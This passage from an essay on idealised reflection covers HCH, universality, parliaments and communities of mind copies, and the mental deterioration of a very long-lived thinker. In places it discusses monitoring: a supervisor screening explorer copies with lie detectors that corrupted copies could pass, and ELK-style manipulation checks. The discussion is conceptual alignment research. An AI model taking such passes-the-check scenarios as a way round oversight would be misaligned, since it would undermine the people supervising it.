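The other advantage is that the copies communicate in writing, so other copies can examine every message in as much detail as they like. Christiano lists several precautions a copy can take. Before any step, it can ask whether the step might introduce an error and how to reduce the risk. It can repeat a check in a different way and see whether the results agree. It can ask whether looking at a particular answer might lead it to make a mistake. And it can divide a large issue into many more questions instead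 of settling it in one sitting.

A lone thinker can take some of these precautions too, but once a bad argument has persuaded them, they are checking an argument they already believe. In HCH, a copy who has fallen for a bad argument can pass the conclusion upwards, but whoever receives it can put the argument to other copies who have never seen it. Those copies may fall for it as well, since they are the same person. Christiano's intuition is that a careful person could remove errors faster than they introduce new ones. Whether they can depends on how reliable each check is.

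A written record contains what copies told one another, but not the thinking that led each copy to its answer. Splitting the work into smaller steps leaves less hidden inside any one mind, but also gives each copy less context. Every exchange can look sensible while the inquiry as a whole goes wrong. Ought suggests a command that turns the entire tree into data for copies to inspect. However, each copy could take in only a small part of it, so they would have to understand a huge inquiry by combining many small observations. If they can't yet solve hard problems that way, they may not be able to find out what is going wrong either.

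### The four-year-old

All these methods require a person who knows how to use them. Christiano himself worries about a four-year-old who has a few days and can look up their own considered judgment on any question. The child's view of political economy would probably be no better than their first reaction. They would also play terrible chess, even though they could use the method that makes an adult's play perfect. An adult with only a few seconds for each question would do badly too.

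Adults may be in the same position as a four-year-old without seeing it. If a process wouldn't have helped a less intelligent version of someone, a more intelligent version might look back and say the process was fine but the person wasn't clever enough to carry it out. Christiano replies that there may be a threshold. A four-year-old doesn't think to ask "How should I approach this question?", whereas an adult does and has time to use the answer. A person above the threshold would be universal, meaning that with enough help from copies they could reach any conclusion that better reasoners could reach. Christiano accepts that if there is no threshold, the child's failure strongly suggests adults will fail too, but he still expects an adult's considered judgment to be much wiser than the adult.

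Zhu tries to make universality more plausible with a calculation. Suppose someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years. Suppose also that each 20-point drop in IQ, down to 120, makes progress 100 times slower. Then someone with an IQ of 120 could prove the theorem in 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion years. At a day per person, that work would fit into a tree with only 13 levels in which each person asks ten questions.

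The calculation assumes the disputed claim that a less able thinker can make up for any difference in ability with a finite amount of extra time. If the same ratio held at every level of ability, a chimpanzee could eventually do what the cleverest person can, but according to Zhu, Christiano thinks chimpanzees aren't universal. So the ratio must stop holding at some level. The calculation can't show that this level is below that of the people who would be in the tree, or that the cleverest of them could eventually work out anything.

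For HCH to define good judgment, a universal reasoner has to know which reasoning to trust, as well as be able to carry it out. A patient child who could follow simple written rules could, with enough copies, carry out every step of a chess program that plays far better than the child does. But the child wouldn't know why the program's moves were good, and couldn't tell it from a bad program. Adults could likewise carry out reasoning they don't understand.

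Christiano later tried to state this requirement precisely in *Towards formalizing universality*. He compares two sets of beliefs from the viewpoint of an observer. Let E be the observer's expectations, E<sub>1</sub> those of HCH and E<sub>2</sub> those of some rival computation. E<sub>1</sub> dominates E<sub>2</sub> if, for every bounded quantity *X* and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

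E[*X* | Φ(E<sub>1</sub>, E<sub>2</sub>)] = E[E<sub>1</sub>[*X*] | Φ(E<sub>1</sub>, E<sub>2</sub>)].

The observer still accepts HCH's estimate after learning what the rival computation implies. If HCH's estimate of the chance that a dam will fail is 2% and the rival's is 30%, the observer settles on 2%. A question-answering system is universal in this sense if, for every computation, a version of the system scaled to that computation dominates any beliefs one could reasonably attribute to the computation.

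Computations are hard for HCH to dominate when they search through many programs and keep one that has predicted well. The program's record is a good reason to trust it, so HCH can't dominate it by ignoring it. Suppose the program deduces its predictions from assumptions, such as that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. The copies can check how well the assumptions fit past observations, conclude that they are probably true, and then follow the deductions themselves. But if a program's success depended on patterns that no human could understand, the copies would be no more able to follow it than a four-year-old is to follow political economy.

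Christiano doesn't expect even idealised versions of HCH to be universal if the people in them can receive arbitrarily complex material, because some of it would probably make them behave badly. He would restrict each person to a range of inputs small enough for them to handle sensibly. But a strict limit would keep people from using knowledge and skills that depend on seeing a lot at once.

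## The case for a community of copies that deliberate together

Several writers have imagined a middle ground between HCH and a lone thinker, in which many versions of a person live alongside one another. They talk freely, become experts in different things and check each other's work, and some start again from an earlier copy when something goes wrong. The aim is to avoid the weaknesses of both models. A copy in HCH sees only a little at a time, which keeps it fairly safe from ideas that might corrupt it but also stops it from learning much. A lone thinker can learn almost anything, but has nobody nearby to notice if the learning goes wrong.

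### Growing up together

The best-known proposal of this kind concerns humankind, not a single person. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI system should work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". The last condition rules out predicting who someone would become if they made every decision "alone in a padded cell". People influence each other, so a prediction that left this out would be less accurate and would miss the ways company makes people kinder. The system may ignore some social influences, such as the effect of watching the most appealing trash television.

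Copies of one person are weaker company than other people. If Anna is impatient with her brother, her thousand copies are too, and none of them knows what her impatience is like for him. A community meant to supply what the padded cell lacks probably has to include other people.

Yudkowsky also describes three measures of how far to trust the resulting wishes. Spread is how unpredictable they are, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is how far they contradict each other, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if they had one but would complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain a wish to the person as they are now. The system considers the strength and clarity of a preference as well as how many people hold it, so a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might block a weak and muddled one held by 60%.

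All three quantities weaken a demand for action more than a warning. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake for reasons nobody alive could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. If the wishes are too chaotic to predict, the system should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut itself down. The same caution would suit a community of copies. The more its members have changed, the less readily the original person could accept their instructions, though their warnings would lose less force.

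### Parliaments and markets of selves

A community also needs a way to reach a joint verdict. crazy88 and the co-author borrow one from Nick Bostrom, who suggested a parliament for dealing with moral uncertainty. An AI system simulates many versions of a person, starting from different moments in their life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions then vote and bargain in a parliament.

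Suppose three versions of Anna sit in the parliament. One became a surgeon, one joined a monastery and one stayed in her home village. The surgeon badly wants the actual Anna to study medicine, and the monastic Anna badly wants her to spend an hour a day in silence. Each proposal is mildly opposed by the other two. If the parliament votes on the proposals separately, both fail by two votes to one. But if the surgeon and the monastic Anna agree to vote for each other's proposals, both pass. They don't need a common scale for comparing their wishes, because each only has to judge whether the bargain is worth making.

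A parliament of copies offers an answer to Sobel's complaint that an idealised person amounts to many advisors who disagree. It also avoids a problem that a single advisor would face. Sobel held that some lives can only be judged by living them, and that living one can make a person a worse judge of another. A single advisor would therefore have to live every life in turn, forgetting each before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. This might drive them mad. Even if it didn't, they might no longer see a remembered life as they had while living it. In a parliament, each member lives only one life, so nobody has to forget anything.

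However, no member can then compare their own life with all the others from experience, so the surgeon may overrate surgery. The result also depends on who has a seat. With two more villagers in Anna's parliament, the bargain would fail by three votes to two. If most of the lives open to a person would drive them insane, choosing members at random could lead to what crazy88 and the co-author call "a vote by the mad". Someone also has to choose the voting rule, because the parliament can't vote until it has one. Members might still decide, as Sobel feared, that the actual Anna would be better off dead. crazy88 and the co-author defend the parliament only as a way for an AI system to learn roughly what is good for someone. They accept that its flaws might be fatal if its verdicts were supposed to define what is good.

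In Coefficient Giving's *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* (published when the grant-maker was called Open Philanthropy), Luke Muehlhauser treats a moral judgment as a prediction of what he would value after an idealised process. He makes this concrete by imagining that someone has scanned his brain without harming it and created a large population of copies. The copies learn many facts, consider many moral arguments, have various new experiences and then advise him together. In another description, they also argue with other people and run markets in which they trade and bet.

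Betting makes copies reveal how confident they are and reduces the influence of those who are repeatedly wrong. But copies couldn't bet directly on whether fish matter morally. They could only bet on what the community will think by some later date, and the winners would be those who predict opinion well, even if opinion is getting worse. Muehlhauser does something similar when he predicts what he will think about a case in two months, a prediction he can check. This is good practice in forecasting, but it is little evidence of where centuries of argument would lead. He also doubts that all his readers would arrive at the same values, so each would need their own community.

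### Supervisors and explorers

Carlsmith begins with a single ghost of himself, which has unlimited patience and can go anywhere in space and time. It is hardly more intelligent than he is and can't alter its own mind, and he trusts it partly because it is ordinary. He then lets the ghost make copies, use any technology, meet any actual or possible human being and create new people. Some ghosts try out changes to their own minds while a crowd of others watches in case something goes wrong. Carlsmith calls the result a ghost civilization. He would defer to it readily at first and less so as its members became harder to understand. He treats it only as a source of advice.

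A commenter on his essay proposed one way for some copies to watch over others. A supervisor copy sends many explorer copies into a secure room and locks it. The explorers pursue a risky line of thought and write down their conclusion. The supervisor may read it only if every explorer passes a lie-detector test while stating that they encountered no "memetic hazard", an idea that harms the people who take it in. The commenter adds that all the copies should be treated very well, including explorers who never influence anything outside the simulation.

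The lie detector would catch explorers who hid what had happened to them, but not those who didn't know. Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist's explorers could read it, sincerely report that they had met no hazard and had only come to see life more clearly, and pass the test. The supervisor would then read their conclusion without knowing whether the novel had taught them something or corrupted them.

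*Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report by Christiano's Alignment Research Center, suggests a check for manipulation that doesn't depend on what the affected person believes. Suppose someone watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips. Five years later the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful, and nothing in their reasoning looks suspicious. But beforehand they would have been equally happy to watch any of many other advertisements. If an AI system can predict what they would have concluded after each of those, it will find that nearly all the other versions of them care little for paperclips. The actual viewer's unusual conclusion suggests manipulation, even if nobody can say how it worked.

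A supervisor could use the same method by sending explorers along different routes and distrusting any conclusion that only one route leads to. But a rare insight would look just like a rare corruption. The comparison could even favour the wrong conclusion. In the report's example, people stay sane only in air of a particular composition. Most of the atmospheres they might have breathed would slowly drive them mad, so the average verdict would be mad. The report therefore allows the average to be overruled based on how closely each situation resembles the conditions to which humans have adapted.

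### Starting again from a saved copy

Once a supervisor decides that an explorer has gone wrong, the community can replace the explorer with a copy saved before the trouble began. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes such restarts in detail. He is writing about how economic competition would affect emulations, which are software models of particular human brains, but a community meant for reflection could use the same methods.

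An employer regularly saves the state of an emulation and identifies when it was most productive. For each short task, the employer starts a copy from that moment, lets it do the task and deletes it. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson calls such short-lived copies "spurs". If the task requires preparation, the emulation first learns what it needs, and the employer saves a new state to copy. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times over for work that takes less than an hour.

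The new saved states are the main difference from HCH, where everyone starts from the same morning. A member could study economics for ten years, save a copy, and restart it for each economic question, so that it always answers fresh from its studies. The copy would keep what the member had learned, along with any change in values during those years. Restarting undoes only what came after the saved state, so the community has to choose its saved states carefully. Shulman suggests checking copies' loyalties through psychological tests, staged situations and inspection of their software. Every later copy from the same state begins with the same motives, which have little time to change if it runs only briefly.

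All this requires copies who accept deletion. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group whose members would sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. He thinks suitable people already exist, and cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies. He also points out that a state could staff its whole police force with copies that never change their minds, because each restart preserves whatever values the saved copy has. Such a force could protect a liberal constitution or make a dictatorship permanent.

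Hanson expects minds to lose flexibility as they gain experience, so he has his own reason to want fresh copies. But in *Shulman On Superorgs* he objects that a population of brief copies of one version would produce far fewer new ideas. Copies who spend years on different jobs adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into a single mind. The version that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson also doubts that copies need identical values to cooperate. People with different aims already cooperate through property, contracts and trade, and copies could agree to the terms of their lives before they are created.

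For a community trying to find out what someone should value, Hanson's objection is a reason to keep long-lived specialists alongside the brief copies. An Anna who has studied biology for twenty years and another who has studied ethics for as long would have to keep talking to each other, since nobody could combine them. Contracts would help them share time and computing power, but would be less help in deciding which of them was right. If influence went to whoever earned the most, the richest copies would get their way on questions where they had no special knowledge.

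### Handing over one step at a time

The actual person still has to decide whether to trust a community that may become very unlike them. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Christiano suggested building up to such a community in "baby steps". People could first imagine themselves free from the threat of catastrophe or conflict, then let these slightly better-placed selves choose the next improvement. Another commenter made the same point with the example of a tired, cold philosopher, who should get warm and rested before thinking about organising a conference.

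Christiano thinks improving a person's situation quickly becomes less useful once the most obvious problems are fixed, because people then face hard questions about which improvements are best. Even the early steps involve value judgments, because a person has conflicting desires and different improvements may strengthen different ones.

The Alignment Research Center's report turns this into a procedure, which Christiano came to prefer to his 2012 proposal. An AI system predicts the situations a person could be in after, say, 24 hours. The person picks the possible successor they would most trust to decide what happens next, and that successor does the same. They can choose a later self, someone else or a machine, and can think for longer before handing over. The AI system only has to protect people and gather resources for them to use once they have decided, so it doesn't have to know what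 they will want in the distant future.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* compares this to a bucket brigade and notes that small errors could add up. A century of daily steps is about 36,500 steps. If each carries a one-in-100,000 chance of a mistake that is never corrected, the chain has a 69% chance of avoiding any. If the risk is one in 10,000, the chance falls below 3%. So the procedure depends heavily on later people noticing and correcting earlier mistakes. The report points out that ordinary life already works this way, since what people do today affects who they will be tomorrow, and their hope of reaching good conclusions rests on the same chain. This is a fair reply to the worry that the procedure adds a new danger, but it doesn't show that the chain reaches good conclusions.

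### Whether a sealed community keeps its standards

Christiano wants people to be able to deliberate without the result depending on who is winning a competition. If Alice and Bob compete for years, both will become the kind of people who win, and their eventual views will reflect that. Christiano would have AI systems earn money and provide security for Alice and Bob while they take their time deciding what they want.

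The researcher Wei Dai asked whether people learned to reason as well as they do only because they had to compete. In Dai's account, today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to catch up in living standards. Without that pressure, standards might drift as fashions in clothing do, since people also use beliefs to signal what sort of person they are. New technology can also disrupt good habits, and Dai thinks cable news and social media already have. A community of copies would be even more sheltered than Alice and Bob, because its members could begin to argue badly without risking a failed harvest or an invasion.

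Christiano agreed that competition is an important check on people's sanity and that removing it is scary, but he saw little evidence that societies backslide permanently. Dai replied that such evidence is hard to find because nobody can see the far future, and that the backsliding visible today is already severe. Dai thought bad deliberation would probably lose more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano put the loss at about 10% from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% from mistakes that are harder to avoid. He thought competition might prevent half of the first kind and few of the second. By his figures, sealing the community off would lose a little over 5% of the future's potential value, which he might accept in return for conclusions that don't depend on who is strongest.

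He also suggested ways to keep some of the discipline. A careful community would look for choices that would make it lose to outsiders and ask whether it still stood by them. It could also allow harmless forms of competition, such as states trying to be the best place to live. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) are more optimistic about such competition, arguing that markets and democracy have steered liberal societies past crises much like those now predicted for the far future. Copies could hold elections and run markets too, but the societies that came through those crises contained many different people, who learned from real shortages and lost wars when their ideas had failed.

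Copies allow one kind of competition that real societies can't arrange. Someone could start a hundred separate communities from the same saved state, let them run for a century, and continue only the one that had reasoned best. On a question of value, though, the judge would have to be either a member of one of the communities or the original person, who wanted the communities' help because the question was too hard to answer alone.

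## Does a person who thinks for a very long time deteriorate?

The hardest test proposed for a single mind is to live many lives in turn, forgetting each before the next, and then remember them all. A parliament of copies avoids this test. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, used this amnesia model to argue that we can't define a person's well-being as what they would want if they were fully informed. The forgetting is necessary because if an ideal version of Anna remembered being a surgeon, she couldn't find out what her home village is like for someone who has never known anything else.

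Twenty either-or decisions allow 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, different lives, so at 80 years each Anna would have 84 million years to remember. In some of those lives she would have killed someone or lost a child, and she would remember holding opposite convictions with equal sincerity. Sobel thought the process might drive her insane, in which case her advice would be worthless.

A defender can stipulate that the adviser stays sane. The theory already gives her perfect knowledge and reasoning, so one more improvement seems harmless. But crazy88 and the co-author reply that perhaps any adviser similar enough to Anna to set the standard for her good would go insane, in which case requiring sanity would rule out every suitable adviser. For example, someone who can recall a million bereavements without distress may not love people in the way Anna does.

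This rejoinder is speculative, since nobody has shown that sanity and similarity conflict. Sobel's premise that judging some lives requires living them is also open to doubt. People can judge a heroin addict's life without taking heroin, and taking it might make them worse judges. Long deliberation also requires less of a mind than the amnesia model, because a person can think about a question for a thousand years without living any life but their own.

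### Rosati's adviser without a character

Connie Rosati, who gave ideal advisor theories their name, raised a related problem in 1995. Norlin (1995), in a review of her article, explains it by contrasting the choice of a life with the choice of an ice cream flavour. Someone who chooses peach over licorice keeps the tastes they had before, but someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity is choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. A normal person must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would need a character so changeable that they might have no personality of their own on which to base a preference.

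Rosati also argued that even a coherent adviser might lack authority. Suppose someone without empathy freely points out their friends' faults. The adviser needs empathy to understand how this feels to the friends, and may then want the person to stop. But the person may not care what a more empathetic version of themselves wants. Similarly, if someone hates chocolate, the fact that an imaginary chocolate-loving self would order a chocolate pie gives them no reason to order one.

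Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply only to theories in which the adviser knows everything about the available lives. A theory based on everything the person is capable of knowing might escape her arguments. Long deliberation seems closer to this kind of theory, since a human thinker learns only what a human can. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends full-information theories. Rosati had objected that these theories tie a person to their current motives and so can't properly address what kind of person to become. Beaulieu replies by treating the person's ideals as part of those motives.

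### Five kinds of deterioration

People who say a mind would deteriorate might mean any of five things: it would have a mental breakdown, as Sobel's adviser does; its memory would fill up; it would become less flexible; it would fixate on one line of thought; or its values would drift. These problems have different causes, so giving the thinker an ideal body and ideal surroundings would prevent only some of them.

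A person who breaks down can no longer reason coherently or look after themselves. An ideal body would rule out dementia and other brain diseases, and ideal surroundings would rule out loneliness and fear. But the person could still break down because of something they remember or discover.

Even a healthy brain has limited storage, but a thousand years of thinking might not fill it. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that people retain about a billion bits over a lifetime. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated from measurements in rats that a synapse, a connection between brain cells, can store about 4.7 bits. A brain with 10<sup>14</sup> such synapses could hold about 470,000 lifetimes of memories. This is an upper limit, because the brain needs most of its connections for other things. Forgetting is a more immediate problem, since people of 80 have forgotten most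 of what they read at 20, and someone who has worked on a question for 900 years may not remember why it mattered.

Someone who has lost flexibility finds it hard to take up new ideas of any kind. An ideal body would remove whatever part of this difficulty comes from ageing cells, but not the part that comes from habit and accumulated knowledge.

Fixation can happen to a flexible person within minutes. In 1942 Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out amounts of water with three jars. With jars holding 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 by filling the second jar, then pouring from it to fill the first once and the third twice. After solving several problems this way, people had to get 20 units from jars of 23, 49 and 3. Most used the same long method and missed the short one, 23 − 3. A rest or an interruption may reduce fixation, so good surroundings could help, though a healthy body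 offers little protection.

A person's values can drift without illness or hardship. Ideal surroundings could even make drift more likely, as with the thinker who hasn't felt hunger for 500 years.

### Isolation and confinement

Most of the evidence on mental breakdown in humans comes from people in bad conditions. In the early 1950s, psychologists at McGill University paid 22 male students $20 a day to lie on a bed in a small room, wearing goggles that let in light but no shapes, and gloves and cuffs that dulled touch. Few would stay longer than two or three days, and some hallucinated. Many had planned to review their studies or work out an essay, but found they couldn't think clearly about anything for long.

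Company and work make confinement easier to bear. In 2010 and 2011, six men spent 520 days in a mock spacecraft in Moscow for Mars-500, a simulated mission to Mars. Mathias Basner and colleagues tested them every week. One man reported depressive symptoms in 93% of the weeks, usually below the level that counts as mild depression. Another developed persistent insomnia and often did badly on alertness tests. Two showed no disturbance or distress.

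Even solitary confinement doesn't affect everyone the same way. Researchers in Colorado followed about 250 male prisoners for a year, some in solitary confinement and others in ordinary prison or a psychiatric unit. On average, those in solitary didn't deteriorate more than the others, though the researchers had expected them to get worse. Critics replied that prisoners may have hidden their symptoms, and that some in the comparison groups had also spent time in isolation. Other studies have found much more self-harm among people in solitary.

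A thousand years is about 700 times as long as Mars-500, and the six men knew when they would get out. These studies suggest that stimulation and company matter a great deal, and that anyone who wants a lone thinker to last should choose the person carefully. They can't rule out slow damage that would take a century to appear. Even a small yearly risk would add up. If a thinker had a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a permanent breakdown, they would have only a 37% chance of reaching the end of the millennium sane.

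### Fatigue and longer thought

A person thinking in good surroundings still gets tired. Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022), in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control*, had 24 people do demanding memory and attention tasks for more than six hours, while 16 others did easier versions. During the day, both groups also made choices about money, such as whether to take a smaller sum now or a larger one later. The group with harder tasks increasingly chose rewards that came quickly or took little effort. Brain scans also showed that this group had more glutamate, a chemical brain cells use to signal, in a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in self-control.

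Wiehler and colleagues suggest that hard thinking makes further self-control harder because potentially toxic substances build up and the brain has to recycle them. The scans alone can't settle this. The theory concerns glutamate that collects outside cells, and Möller (2022), in *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance*, examines how well it fits with how glutamate is normally distributed between the inside and outside of cells.

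Whether a person can think for a very long time without deteriorating depends mainly on whether they fully recover from fatigue. According to the review *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery*, brain activity takes several minutes to approach its earlier pattern after a memory task, and longer after a harder one. A night's sleep presumably brings much more recovery. A thinker who sleeps well could start each morning fresh, so daily tiredness probably wouldn't prevent a thousand years of thought. But a one-day experiment can't detect a small amount of fatigue that remains after each night and builds up over 365,000 days.

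Extra thinking time is worth having only if it improves people's answers. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments*, collected about 25,000 probability judgments that people made after different amounts of time. Some were about rough numerical estimates, and others were about whether political statements were true, which people could research online. Slower judgments were better than fast ones, but by less than the researchers had expected.

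Evans and colleagues wanted to train algorithms to predict people's slow judgments from their fast ones. An AI system following Christiano's indirect proposals would need to do something similar, because it would have to predict what a person would conclude after much longer thought. But people's fast and slow judgments differed little, and differences between individuals were hard to separate from noise, so the researchers thought their data probably wasn't a good test of such predictions. The judgments also took minutes at most. A thousand years of thought, at 2,000 hours a year, is 12 million times as long as ten minutes.

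More thought can also make a judgment worse. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked 49 students to taste and rate five strawberry jams. Some first wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking each one. The correlation with expert tasters' ratings was 0.55 for students who gave no reasons and 0.11 for those who did. Wilson and Schooler thought that people who analyse their preferences tend to focus on reasons that are easy to put into words, even if those reasons had little to do with their original reaction. A person who spends centuries explaining their values to themselves could make the same mistake on a larger scale.

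Researchers can test longer reasoning more directly in language models, because they can vary its length and score the answers. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues built tasks on which more reasoning lowered accuracy. In one, a model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, with a 61% chance that the apple is a Red Delicious, and must count the fruits. When Anthropic's Claude models reasoned for longer, irrelevant details like this percentage misled them more often. In another task, models had to predict students' grades from their habits. When they reasoned for longer, some gave less weight to hours of study, a good predictor, and more weight to plausible but weaker predictors.

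The researchers looked for tasks of this kind, and longer reasoning usually helps models with difficult mathematics. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues separated the errors a model repeats on every attempt from those that vary between attempts. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their errors that varied. So even a system without a body to tire may become less consistent the longer it reasons. It is unclear how far this applies to people, who can sleep, put a problem aside and come back to it.

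### Ageing and accumulated knowledge

Ageing offers the longest record of what happens to a working mind, though it covers less than a century. *Memory-related default–executive coupling across the lifespan* reports that people's memory for events and their context was stable from age 20 to about 30, then declined, with larger differences from their forties. *Prediction in the Aging Brain* reports that older adults have trouble unlearning recent associations that no longer apply, but do at least as well as younger adults on tests of general knowledge.

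Some of this slowing may come from knowing more. *The myth of cognitive decline* (Ramscar, Hendrix and colleagues, 2014) reports simulations of a learning model that gained knowledge without losing any capacity to process information. As the model learned more, its results on standard tests became more like those of older adults, because it had more memories to search. For example, older people learn unrelated word pairs such as "jury" and "eagle" more slowly. In an article on Medical Xpress (2014), the co-author Harald Baayen attributed this to how much they know about which words don't belong together. Ramscar added that older people's brains don't get weak and that "they simply know more."

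The simulations show that knowledge could produce these patterns, but not that it accounts for all the changes in real people. *Semantic Representations Are Updated Across the Lifespan Reflecting Diachronic Language Change* treats decline and lifelong learning as compatible explanations. Researchers have found that people's networks of word associations are larger but sparser in old age than in middle age. This might be because older people have trouble retrieving some words, or because a lifetime of reading has changed how they connect them.

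Ramscar's explanation is more reassuring about old age than about a thinker who never ages. An ideal body would prevent slowing caused by damaged cells, but slowing caused by knowledge would continue for as long as the person kept learning. How much recall slowed would depend on how memory search works. If search time grew in proportion to the number of memories, someone with 20 times as many would take 20 times as long to recall anything. But a search that repeatedly halves a sorted list needs about 20 steps for a million items and only about 25 for 20 million. Nobody knows which is closer to how a thousand-year-old brain would behave. A person with unlimited time could tolerate slow recall, as long as they still found the right memory.

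Robin Hanson expects a more serious problem. On The Jim Rutt Show, he described an economy of emulated workers who run about a thousand times faster than ordinary humans. After roughly a century of their own experience, they have to retire because their minds have become too fragile to compete with younger workers. Emulations have no ageing cells, so experience itself would cause this fragility. Hanson bases the claim partly on software, which in his view becomes harder to change as programmers keep adapting it.

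Lemire (2015) disputes Hanson's view in *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*. The Linux kernel contained more than 20 million lines of code by over 14,000 programmers, and Lemire considers it far more flexible than the original version. He attributes this largely to modularity. If a phone's sound is faulty, the problem is probably in the few thousand lines that control it, so programmers can ignore the rest. Brains are partly modular too, since a stroke can leave someone unable to read but otherwise unimpaired. If Hanson were right, heavily revised software should age faster than software that programmers rarely touch, but Lemire believes the opposite.

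Linux has thousands of people to test it, remove old parts and reject bad changes, whereas a lone thinker has to revise their own mind while using it. On the other hand, Lemire points out that people may become less flexible partly because they have little to gain from new skills once they can make a living with their old ones. Someone with 900 years left has much more reason to learn a better method than a researcher near retirement, who may sensibly keep to a familiar one.

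Hanson's estimate is also about how long a mind can stay competitive at work. A mind too inflexible to keep a job might still be good at the one question it has studied for a century. But a thousand years is ten times his limit, and if he is roughly right, the thinker would spend most of that time unable to take up a really new idea.

### Values that change along the way

People's values change even within an ordinary lifetime, and people are poor at predicting how much. In 2013 Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported surveys of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. At every age, people expected their personality, values and preferences to change less over the next ten years than people ten years older said theirs had changed over the last ten. Faulty memory could explain some of the gap. Someone who thought for a thousand years would live through a hundred decades, and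 even small unforeseen changes in each might add up to a large one.

If Anna changes her mind because she learns she was wrong, that is not drift, since she would have wanted to find out. Cases in which the earlier and later selves each reject the other's judgment are harder, and philosophers have studied a real version of this in dementia. *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* (2014) describes Rupina, a woman well informed about Alzheimer's who writes an instruction that, if she develops the disease, doctors should not treat her for any life-threatening condition. The article casts doubt on whether such past wishes bear on what is good for the person later.

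*Remaining True to Ourselves* describes one view of such cases, the Presentist Model, on which someone's past values don't affect their interests now, because people have an interest in something only if they can still care about it. If this is right, a thinker who has lost all concern for privacy by year 900 no longer has an interest in it, whatever they wanted at the start. But the original Anna does care about privacy, and she wanted an answer to act on in her own life. The thinker's indifference could therefore give her a reason not to follow the advice.

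### Noticing one's own impairment

A thinker who notices a problem can rest or ask for help, but impaired people often don't notice that they are impaired. In 2003 Hans Van Dongen and colleagues reported an experiment with 48 healthy adults, most of whom spent four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks. On some tests, those with six hours or less eventually performed as badly as people who had gone one or two nights without sleep. Yet they rated themselves only slightly sleepier than before, and were largely unaware of how much their performance had declined.

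In philosophy, higher-order evidence is evidence about whether one's own reasoning is reliable. In an example David Christensen gave in 2010, a junior doctor diagnoses a patient, and then a nurse points out that the doctor has been awake for 36 hours. The doctor's lack of sleep is not evidence about the patient's illness, but the doctor should become less confident in the diagnosis and check it again.

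In Adam Elga's example, a pilot calculates that the plane has enough fuel to reach a distant airport. The pilot then learns that the plane may be high enough to cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning without any obvious sign. Repeating the calculation doesn't help much, because a pilot with hypoxia would probably feel just as sure the second time.

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio has questioned whether higher-order evidence, such as the pilot's, can undermine a conclusion reached by good reasoning. If the pilot calculated correctly, the fuel gauge still supports the conclusion. But a passenger who can't check the calculation has good reason to worry, and someone who wants to use a thousand-year thinker's answer is in the same position. The thinker also has higher-order evidence from the outset, since no human mind has ever run for so long. They can't distrust everything they think,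 because they would then have to distrust their reasons for doing so.

A self-test helps only if impaired thinkers are likely to fail it. Suppose one thinker in ten has deteriorated by year 1,000. If 95% of sound thinkers and 90% of impaired ones pass a self-test, a pass lowers the chance of impairment only from 10% to 9.5%. If 95% of sound thinkers but 20% of impaired ones pass an independent test, a pass lowers the chance to 2.3%.

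An earlier self could provide such a test. Before starting, Anna could save a copy of her mind and have the computer wake a duplicate for a day each century. This earlier Anna could set logic problems whose answers she had sealed in advance, and ask her older self to recall why they began the inquiry. She could search the notes for arguments that recur under new names. To test for fixation, she could use a puzzle like Luchins's and see whether the older Anna misses a short solution that she herself finds at once. If the older Anna failed badly, the inquiry could restart from a saved state.

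Value drift would be much harder for her to judge. If the older Anna no longer cares about privacy, the earlier Anna will see the change immediately, but she may not be able to tell whether it is a mistake or a discovery. She can ask for the argument and check each step, unless it depends on ideas that take 50 years to learn. If she spends 50 years learning them, she runs the same risks as the thinker she is checking.

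The older Anna may also have become very persuasive, and she knows which arguments work on her younger self. The earlier Anna should therefore write down, before they speak, which changes she would accept and what evidence she would need for each. She could then refuse any change she had not foreseen, but this would also rule out discoveries she could not have imagined when she began.

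## Can long thinking be divided into short pieces?

Ideas that take 50 years to learn are a problem for delegation too. A lone thinker has time to learn them, at the risk of changing along the way, but a copy in HCH has a day at most. HCH can use such ideas only if many copies, none of whom has mastered them, can together do the work of someone who has.

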